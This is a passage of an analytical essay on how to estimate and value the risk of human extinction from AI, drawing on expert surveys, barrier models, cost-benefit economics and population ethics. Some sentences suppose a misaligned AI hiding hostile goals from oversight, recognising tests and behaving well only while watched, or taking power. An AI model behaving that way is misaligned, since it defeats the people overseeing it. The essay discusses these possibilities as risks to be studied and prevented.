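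This time the institute also calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk before taking the median, which avoids the problem with the ratios above. The median expert attributed about 67% of that risk to AI if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Someone who sees AI as a risk amplifier could accept their numbers but count the same deaths under war or disease.

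*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several other recent figures, which vary more widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said 10 to 20% in August 2026, but added that anyone giving such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner also reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is more than 20 times the institute's highest figure for 2030, most likely because respondents to the two surveys were considering different catastrophes.

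Surveys of AI researchers give more consistent estimates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey, researchers answered four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as extinction. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording, but it doesn't show that the respondents had good grounds for their answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

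### Four barriers to doom

A model of the mechanism would meet van Erven's objection. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a simple one. Instead of describing how AI might destroy humanity, they list four barriers that could prevent it:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
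- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

Doom happens only if all four fail. If T, C, A and O stand for the failure of each barrier in turn, then

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C if T) × P(A if T and C) × P(O if T, C and A)

If each of the four barriers has a 0.5 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who puts each chance at 0.9 gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who puts each at 0.1 gets 0.01%. Their estimates for each barrier differ by a factor of nine, which compounds over four barriers to a factor of 6,561 in the result.

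Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every barrier faces a serious difficulty. AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, and millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to overcome conflicts between people and AI systems over resources and human attempts to control the systems. Oversight must keep up with each new capability, and there may be a dangerous period every time it falls behind. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is at least about 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will hold would need to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to reach 5%.

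Their "doom" includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They also consider the next few thousand years, so even someone who fully agrees with the tournament's participants should give doom a higher probability than extinction by 2100.

The formula is correct, and it does not assume that the barriers are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier failures into account. The difficulty is choosing the numbers. A system with hostile goals might hide them, so oversight could be more likely to fail if alignment has failed. Raising the probability that oversight fails from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the chance of doom, from 6.25% to 11.25%. The model also doesn't determine how many barriers to list, and adding a fifth with a 0.5 chance of failing would halve the original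 6.25%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same arithmetic with conditions for disaster instead of barriers to it. In the version Hadshar quotes, he assigned 65% to people being able to build AI systems that can plan and seek power, 80% to there being strong incentives to use them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65% to some of the systems seeking power in ways that do great damage. These multiply to about 14%. After further steps, he arrived at 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues also arrived at 5%, but people chose the inputs by judgement in both cases, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

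A single number can also hide a lot of uncertainty about those inputs. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that averages mislead when several uncertain probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose each of the four barriers is equally likely to have a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of failing, independently of the others. The average chance of doom is still 6.25%, but there is a 69% chance that the true figure is below 1%. Most of the average comes from the few cases in which most of the barriers are weak. How the uncertainties are connected can matter as much as the probabilities themselves. If all four barriers are instead weak together or strong together, the average rises to about 33%.

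### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not use these probabilities at all. They accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful. But governments have to set priorities, and they give little attention to some conceivable threats, such as an alien invasion. A probability could justify a costly policy only if it were well founded.

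Narayanan and Kapoor find no good grounds for estimating the chance of extinction by AI. Counting requires past events similar enough to the one in question, and there are none for extinction by AI. Modelling works for physical systems such as asteroids, but the outcome with AI depends on what people, companies and governments decide to do. That leaves personal judgement, and they call turning it into percentages "pseudo-quantification". The number looks like a measurement, so a reader may give it more weight than the reasoning behind it deserves. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

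The tournament supports much of this argument. An estimate that depends on who is on the panel, and perhaps on whether they answer in odds or percentages, should not by itself decide whether a government bans a technology. But the argument does not show that the risk is small. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.001% either, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the low figure were correct.

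The argument also applies to risks other than AI. There have been no nuclear wars between great powers to count, and whether one happens will depend on political decisions. Governments still fund early-warning systems and hotlines between leaders without first agreeing on a probability. Their reasons include detailed knowledge of what nuclear weapons do. Comparable knowledge about AI is much thinner, which is why RAND rated the evidence so poorly.

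### Can engineers' methods help?

Probabilistic risk assessment lets engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Nuclear regulators use it to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. For example, if a hypothetical cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed, both should fail together about once in 100,000 years. This estimate assumes that the two failures are independent, so engineers also have to check whether a single event, such as a flood, could disable both pumps.

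Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why probabilistic risk assessment does not transfer easily to AI. A power grid has generators and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. The model can also fail in ways its designers did not list. They compare the model to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Tests give only a lower limit on what a model can do, because they may miss some of its abilities.

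Wisakanto and colleagues therefore make three changes. Assessors search for hazards by going through a system's abilities, knowledge and access one by one, instead of starting from a list of familiar dangers. They then trace how each could lead to harm in the wider world. Finally, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

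This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A reader who disagrees with a band can find the step that produced it, and assessors can revise one step after a new test result instead of guessing the whole answer again. The method works best for dangers with testable steps, such as a model finding a way into a protected network. For extinction, the later steps still depend on judgements about future systems and society's response, which are easier to criticise when written down but may still be wrong.

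### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes giving more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. He calls the lower figure, 17%, Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the upper figure, 67%, Plausibility, which is what remains possible after taking away the evidence against the outcome. The gap between them measures our ignorance, and we can reduce it only by looking at another side.

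In one study that Lohn cites, a group worried about AI gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, and a sceptical group gave 0.1%. The 25% could come from people with plenty of evidence or from people with almost none, if they think a quarter of what they have points to catastrophe. In Lohn's example with almost no evidence, Belief (the lower bound on the probability) is only 0.1%, while Plausibility (the upper bound) is 99.7%. A government advised by people with plenty of evidence might start preparing for a known danger, but one advised by people with almost none would do better to fund research first.

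Some methods for deciding under deep uncertainty don't use probabilities. One compares policies by regret, the difference between what a policy costs and what the best available policy would have cost in the same circumstances. Suppose, with invented costs, that safeguards cost 5 and halve the damage from dangerous AI, while a ban costs 60 and prevents it. If dangerous AI would do damage worth 100, the largest possible regret is 45 for doing nothing, 60 for the ban and 5 for the safeguards. The safeguards are the cautious choice because their largest possible regret is the smallest, however likely dangerous AI is.

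The result changes if the damage would be 10,000. The greatest possible regret is then 4,945 for the safeguards but still 60 for the ban. The method avoids an argument about probability, but the choice depends on how bad the worst case is and which cases are compared. An alien invasion would also produce enormous regret, so someone has to decide which possibilities are credible enough to include. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that help across many estimates. This works well for cheap measures such as incident reporting, but it can't settle disputes about expensive ones.

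### A difference of degree

Evidence about the risk of extinction from AI is worse than evidence about asteroids in almost every respect, but this does not set AI apart from other dangers people have created. There are no past extinctions from engineered pathogens or nuclear war to count, and the chance of disaster from either depends on future decisions by people who may conceal what they are doing.

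The tournament's results also do not support the idea that AI is uniquely hard to forecast. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but their extinction estimates differed by a factor of about eight for AI, about seven for nuclear war and 100 for engineered pathogens. The figure for pathogens depends on the estimates of only seven biorisk experts.

An AI catastrophe is harder to model than a nuclear war or a pandemic. Physicists know what a warhead does, and biologists know a good deal about how infections spread, but the AI systems that might threaten humanity do not exist yet. A future system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which no virus can do, although governments have hidden weapons from inspectors. But researchers can run an AI model thousands of times and examine its internal workings, while nobody can rehearse a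 nuclear war. The evidence about AI could therefore improve faster than the evidence about nuclear war or pandemics, as long as developers let outsiders collect it and the systems they study resemble the ones that would be dangerous.

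## Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis cover AI extinction?

Governments put a price on preventing deaths whenever they decide whether a road needs a crash barrier. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Hardly anyone would accept that amount in exchange for certain death, but the figure comes from small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

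If ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for extinction by AI, governments can weigh that risk against road accidents and pandemics without any special ethical principle. If it fails for extinction by AI, AI may need separate treatment, unless the method fails in the same way for pandemics and nuclear war.

### What Covid-19 suggests about AI

The economist Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, although their estimates have weak foundations. If they are right, giving up a similar share of GDP might be worthwhile.

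Jones gives the comparison limited weight. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Most of it was business lost when people stayed at home rather than a budget that anyone set. In an earlier study, Jones and two colleagues assumed a death rate of 0.44% and calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. A country's losses are therefore a poor guide to how much it values safety. People also cut back during Covid-19 because they could see others falling ill, whereas most spending on AI safety would have to come before any such evidence.

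A more direct estimate uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000 in the United States. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk for certain. Real safety measures would remove only part of the risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much they reduce it.

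### How much spending would be worthwhile?

To include that, Jones models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a decade. The risk falls as spending rises:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half, so spending cannot bring the risk below 0.5%. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, reducing the total from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would reduce it only to 0.625%.

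The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers between 5.9% and 29.5%:

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| **None** | 15.8% |
| **Initial risk of 0.5%** | 8.3% |
| **Initial risk of 2%** | 23.2% |
| **Only a fifth of the risk is removable** | 5.9% |
| **A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk** | 7.2% |
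| **A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it** | 12.5% |
| **A life is worth $5 million** | 8.3% |
| **One future generation counts as well** | 29.5% |

When spending is very effective, the optimal amount falls slightly because less money is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was small or the spending did too little to reduce it. Only the last row of the table gives any weight to people not yet born. Jones concludes that large spending on AI safety can be justified on selfish grounds alone.

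However, these percentages are inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at today's incomes, but it would lower the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch appears to arise because the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but compares the value of life with the consumption given up in only one year. If all ten years of sacrifice count and Jones's other baseline assumptions stay the same, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the right amount to spend is nothing. Including one future generation, as in the last row of the table, raises that return to about $1.27.

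This undermines the large percentages, and with them the claim that selfish reasons are enough in the baseline case, but not the simpler calculation. People who care only about themselves should still be willing to pay a great deal to avoid a 1% chance of death, provided the spending would work. Jones suggested in slides from August 2025 that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify. At $10 million per life, that amount would pay for itself if it lowered every American's risk of death by about one in 33,000. Spending a year's GDP to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would be a bad bargain, but the first few billion dollars might reduce risk at a much lower cost.

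Jones's tables give precise percentages, but he told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," adding that it was far above current spending. His formula isn't specific to AI, and he notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids or climate change.

### When the source of the danger also brings benefits

Nobody asks how large a risk of Covid-19 would be worth accepting, because a natural virus has no benefits to weigh against the deaths it causes. AI, however, might make people much richer and cure diseases, and the systems that could do the most good may also be the most dangerous. Jones's spending model leaves out this tradeoff by assuming that people will develop AI anyway. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits.

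In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a person's annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of that value, or 6% of annual consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another percentage point of income. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

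How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of life then rises slowly, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. Economists often assume that the gains shrink faster. They measure how fast with relative risk aversion, a number that is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If it is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years and a 2% risk.

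The yearly risk of extinction matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from a year of AI is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so starting is not worthwhile, even under log utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nothing known about AI rules out either.

In his second model, AI is a one-time gamble that either kills everyone immediately or delivers its benefits. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. "Unlimited consumption" means AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

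| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01 (almost log utility)** | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In his 2025 slides, Jones gives the limit as "2% or less" for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but according to the paper's table, this is true only for 3.

In Jones's formula, when risk aversion is 2, a year of life at today's average consumption has a value of 6 on a scale where death is 0. No amount of consumption can raise that value above 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of death, or about 14%. People would also get richer without AI, at about 2% a year. On Jones's assumptions, this halves the advantage of AI and lowers the maximum acceptable risk to about 7%.

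The value of longer life isn't subject to that ceiling. Halving mortality in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Because the model discounts later years, this raises the value of the future by only about a third, but that is enough to justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody gets richer. As Jones puts it, mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". A person who would otherwise die of cancer could gain from taking a risk that might kill them sooner.

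A patient considering surgery also asks whether a safer treatment is available, but the table compares AI only with having no AI. If narrower systems could deliver most of the medical progress at a lower risk, the dangerous system would add little benefit, and only a small risk would be worth accepting for it. Waiting a few years for better safety research might have the same effect. Jones acknowledges that his calculations apply only once delay can no longer reduce the risk.

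A patient also decides for themselves, whereas the people affected by AI may disagree about how much risk to accept. Poor people have more to gain from higher consumption, so in Jones's model they should accept larger risks than rich people, and a risk acceptable to one country may be unacceptable to another. AI developers may be more willing to take the risk than either group. Even if everyone agreed on an acceptable risk, the race between AI companies could push them past it because, as Jones told Gilson, one company slowing down would not stop the others.

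AI shares this mix of benefits and dangers with nuclear power and, to some extent, with research on modified pathogens. It stands out because its possible benefits are so large and because the same abilities might produce both the benefits and the danger.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary analysis

Some longtermists think governments should reduce existential risk mainly to protect the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that governments should do much more even if future people count for nothing. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

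Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a 17% chance of a catastrophe within a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They assume a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%. This is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

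Shulman and Thornley then estimate the value of a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear arms agreements, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, this would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays all the costs now and the benefits arrive only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year lowers the value to $646 billion, which is still above the cost. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

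The calculation is deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a standard value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But the case is stronger for some parts of the package than for others. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley can justify without forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. There is no comparable record of AI disasters on which to base such an estimate.

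The case for the AI measures therefore depends on their low cost. By the same cautious method, spending $10 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the spending would achieve it.

The 17% figure is also flawed. Ord's 10% for AI includes futures in which people survive under a permanent dystopia, but Shulman and Thornley treat the full 10% as the risk that at least five billion people die. This affects their estimate of Americans' risk of death, but not the value of reducing that risk by a given amount.

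#### Where they stop

The main rival to this approach is what Shulman and Thornley call a strong longtermist policy, under which it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. It would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government might pay researchers large salaries to leave slightly dangerous fields, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject these sacrifices and that governments should respect their decision.

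They also think that ordinary analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk, because the cheapest and most effective measures already have benefits that exceed their costs, and each further measure adds less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point. But if one programme has already halved the first chance, another that halves the second removes only a quarter of a point.

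The two approaches still set different priorities. Ordinary analysis counts deaths in the near future, so it gives nuclear war a high priority. Longtermists would move some of the money for nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, because Ord thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to end humanity's prospects. The approaches also differ on refuges. A bunker for a few thousand people would save almost nobody alive today, but it might allow civilisation to recover. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens want to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

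### Is $10 million the right price?

The $10 million figure comes from risks of around one in 10,000, and a 1% risk is 100 times larger. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that death is a total loss, unlike a drop in consumption, and that the value of a statistical life is a local measure, which describes how people trade money against risk near the small risks they usually face. Someone who expects to die would pay far more to avoid it, since money is no use to the dead, but can't pay more than they have. The distortion from using the $10 million figure is probably modest at 1%. But for anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, multiplying that chance by $10 million is not a sensible way to estimate what people would pay to avoid it.

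Different parts of government also use different prices. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, argues that agencies apply this value only in certain settings, and inconsistently. Health economists often price years of healthy life instead. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $412 billion, barely more than their package would cost. An older threshold of $50,000 would halve that benefit, and the whole package would then fail a cost-benefit test unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 points. They reply that the older threshold is out of date and that many of their measures would still pass under it.

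The $10 million figure also comes from independent risks. When a roofer falls, other roofers go on working and the family may receive compensation, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. A 1% chance that all Americans die and the certain death of 1% of Americans both mean about 3.3 million deaths on average, and each person's chance of dying is the same, so ordinary analysis gives them the same value. Jones notes that many people think the two should be valued differently, which might justify more caution than his figures imply. Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is an ethical question that applies to engineered pathogens as well as AI.

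A permanent loss of control is harder to value. If AI systems took power but kept everyone alive and comfortable, damage measured by the value of a statistical life would be zero because nobody would have died. Economists could ask what people would pay to remain in charge of their own future, but they can't infer this from wages for dangerous work. Jones's calculations and Shulman and Thornley's therefore omit this outcome, except where they mistakenly count it as mass death.

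### What does a dollar of safety buy?

Shulman and Thornley put a similar price on a life to Jones, but they assume that spending lowers risk much more. In Jones's baseline case, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points, about 20 times as much, though for a package that also deals with nuclear war and pandemics. Neither figure was measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

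Estimates of this kind are easier for pandemics, because researchers can use trials to measure how well a vaccine works. Testing a safety technique on today's AI models does not show whether it would restrain a much more capable system. Jones's formula also assumes that extra spending never makes the risk worse. This assumption could be wrong if safety research encouraged people to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

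Random simulations don't remove this uncertainty. Each of Jones's ten million runs finds the best budget for a world in which the inputs are known. A government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and the average of those ten million budgets may not be the best choice. The results also depend on the ranges Jones picked for the inputs. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10% instead of 2%, the average budget rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%.

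Even a good estimate for AI extinction would not by itself determine how much to spend on preventing it. In *Averting catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each would be worth averting on its own. Paying to prevent one leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent another is a greater sacrifice. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), they found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth at least 10% of annual consumption. A country that spent that much on pandemics would have to assess AI on the basis of its reduced income. Governments that use cost-benefit analysis therefore have reason to consider AI together with other catastrophes, however unusual AI is.

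Whether AI ranks above nuclear war in such an assessment depends on the number of deaths considered, as it did in the 2022 tournament. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate what a cut of one hundredth in each risk by 2050 is worth to the US government. For events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, the cut is worth $8.4 billion for AI and $21 billion for nuclear war. For extinction, it is worth $3.4 billion for AI and $1.1 billion for nuclear war.

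### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying probabilities by outcomes can give absurd results when the outcomes are large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of vast outcomes override everything else.

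Arguments about extinction are vulnerable to this problem if they count everyone who might ever live. Suppose the future could contain 10 quadrillion people (10¹⁶). A policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average. At $10 million per life, the policy would be worth $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. If only the 330 million Americans alive today count, the same policy would be worth about $3.3 million.

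The case for AI safety doesn't have to depend on such sums. In Jones's spending model, the right budget is zero if the initial risk is only 0.1% and the other assumptions stay at baseline. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at a median of 0.38%, or about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. People who accept that estimate would need cheaper or more effective measures than Jones assumes to justify spending. Jones's argument can fail when the risk is small, so not every argument for AI safety is a form of Pascal's mugging.

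But the problem returns if economists assume log utility, under which extra consumption can increase wellbeing without limit. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich would then be worth any chance of extinction short of certainty, even 99.99%. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers formulas that put a ceiling on wellbeing.

Even if wellbeing in any one year has a ceiling, total wellbeing keeps growing as the years add up. If people give the distant future almost the same weight as the present, the loss from extinction becomes so large that hardly any risk is worth taking, even for unlimited consumption. This conclusion reverses if AI also halves mortality. Jones finds that a risk of about 90% then becomes acceptable, because an almost endless series of future people would each live twice as long.

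These results come from counting an enormous future, so an engineered pandemic that threatened the same future would raise the same difficulty. Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by having governments count mainly the people alive today, plus what those people are willing to pay for their descendants. This keeps the sums finite, but it treats extinction as little worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

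## Would an AI catastrophe be a different kind of loss?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

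His reason was how long civilisation could last. It began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If all that possible history took a day, everything so far would take less than a second. A war that left 1% of people alive would be terrible, but most of that history could still follow, whereas a war that killed everyone would prevent it.

People with very different values could accept this argument. Utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. People who care more about art, science and progress towards a just world than about total happiness might expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

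Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. Researchers asked members of the British public a similar question, in which the catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of 99%. According to the British Psychological Society, most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%.

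One possible explanation is that people hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot lose anything. If only the deaths count, and the population is eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more, so the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) gives the example of a third child whom the author could have had but did not. Even if that child would have been happy, it is hard to name anyone who suffered from the decision.

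Person-affecting views cannot easily explain why some harms to the distant future are wrong. Suppose a government chooses a cheap but risky energy policy that causes a disaster centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so its victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for nobody, yet it seems wrong. Parfit concluded that ethics needs a principle about how many people live and how well, whoever they are. He admitted he had not found one without absurd consequences.

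Someone who rejects any such principle can still have strong reasons to prevent extinction, besides the deaths it would cause. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the most important reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations.

All these arguments distinguish extinction from lesser disasters. They apply whatever the cause, including an AI system that killed everyone and then broke down, so they do not distinguish AI from other causes of extinction.

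### What might remain

An AI catastrophe could leave no humans alive but an intelligent system still running. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of human minds carried on. Sauchelli suggests that if some AI systems could count as "us", a future in which only they survived might not always be our extinction.

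On the utilitarian view that Parfit describes, it does not matter who has an experience, so a machine's happiness, if it had any, would count as much as a person's. People who care most about art and science might value a machine's discoveries even if it felt nothing, or they might think a discovery is worth little if nobody understands it. The two groups could therefore disagree about the loss from AI, even though they agree about the loss from a virus.

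Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls a system a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with aligned AI is worth 100, the successor's future must be worth more than 90 to qualify. A future worth 50 would fail, although it would be much better than extinction.

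Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI system can suffer, in which case people should not mistreat it, and whether the universe would be better if the system got what it wanted. A conscious system that wanted only to turn planets into paperclips would deserve decent treatment, but its success would not make up for the loss of humanity.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that the paperclip example is a stereotype. Arguments that the future of AI systems would be worthless rely heavily on the common assumption that, without extraordinary efforts, these systems would have alien or random preferences. Systems trained on human writing might instead acquire some human tastes. Christiano is also wary of optimism. People who think of AI systems as humanity's children imagine them spreading through the galaxy and making strange art, but he thinks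 an automated company spreading through the galaxy and maximising profit is just as realistic.

His best candidate for a good successor is a simulated civilisation that evolved much as ours did. It would be hard to justify valuing its future less than ours merely because it began inside a computer. But nobody is building AI this way. He guessed that the value of what unaligned systems did for themselves might make up for about a quarter of the loss from failing to align them, but thought further reflection could move the figure down to zero or up past 90%. He would still rather build an aligned system, because people could then keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

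Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should arrange its own replacement by artificial beings. He starts from the widely accepted idea that people should not benefit themselves a little by doing far greater harm to future generations, for example by heating the planet, even if their choice also changes who will be born. He thinks anyone who accepts this has no good way to deny that people should also greatly benefit future generations when the sacrifice is comparatively small. Artificial beings could live without disease, old age or cruelty, and the land and energy that now support human lives could support better ones. He therefore concludes that it would be best for future generations to consist of artificial beings. He replies to the objection that a life without limits would be shallow by saying that designers could make artificial beings imperfect too.

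Even if Shiller is right, his argument does not justify an AI takeover. He rules out force and imagines human generations that shrink or give way to artificial ones while the last humans live in comfort. He also assumes that designers could give artificial minds whatever character they wished, but a misaligned AI is one whose designers failed to do this.

#### Would anyone be there?

If the successors had no experiences, a utilitarian would find nothing of value in their lives. The physicist Max Tegmark has described a scenario in which an unconscious AI kills everyone and settles the galaxy. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) calls this outcome "tragically ironic", although its author would welcome replacement by more intelligent beings.

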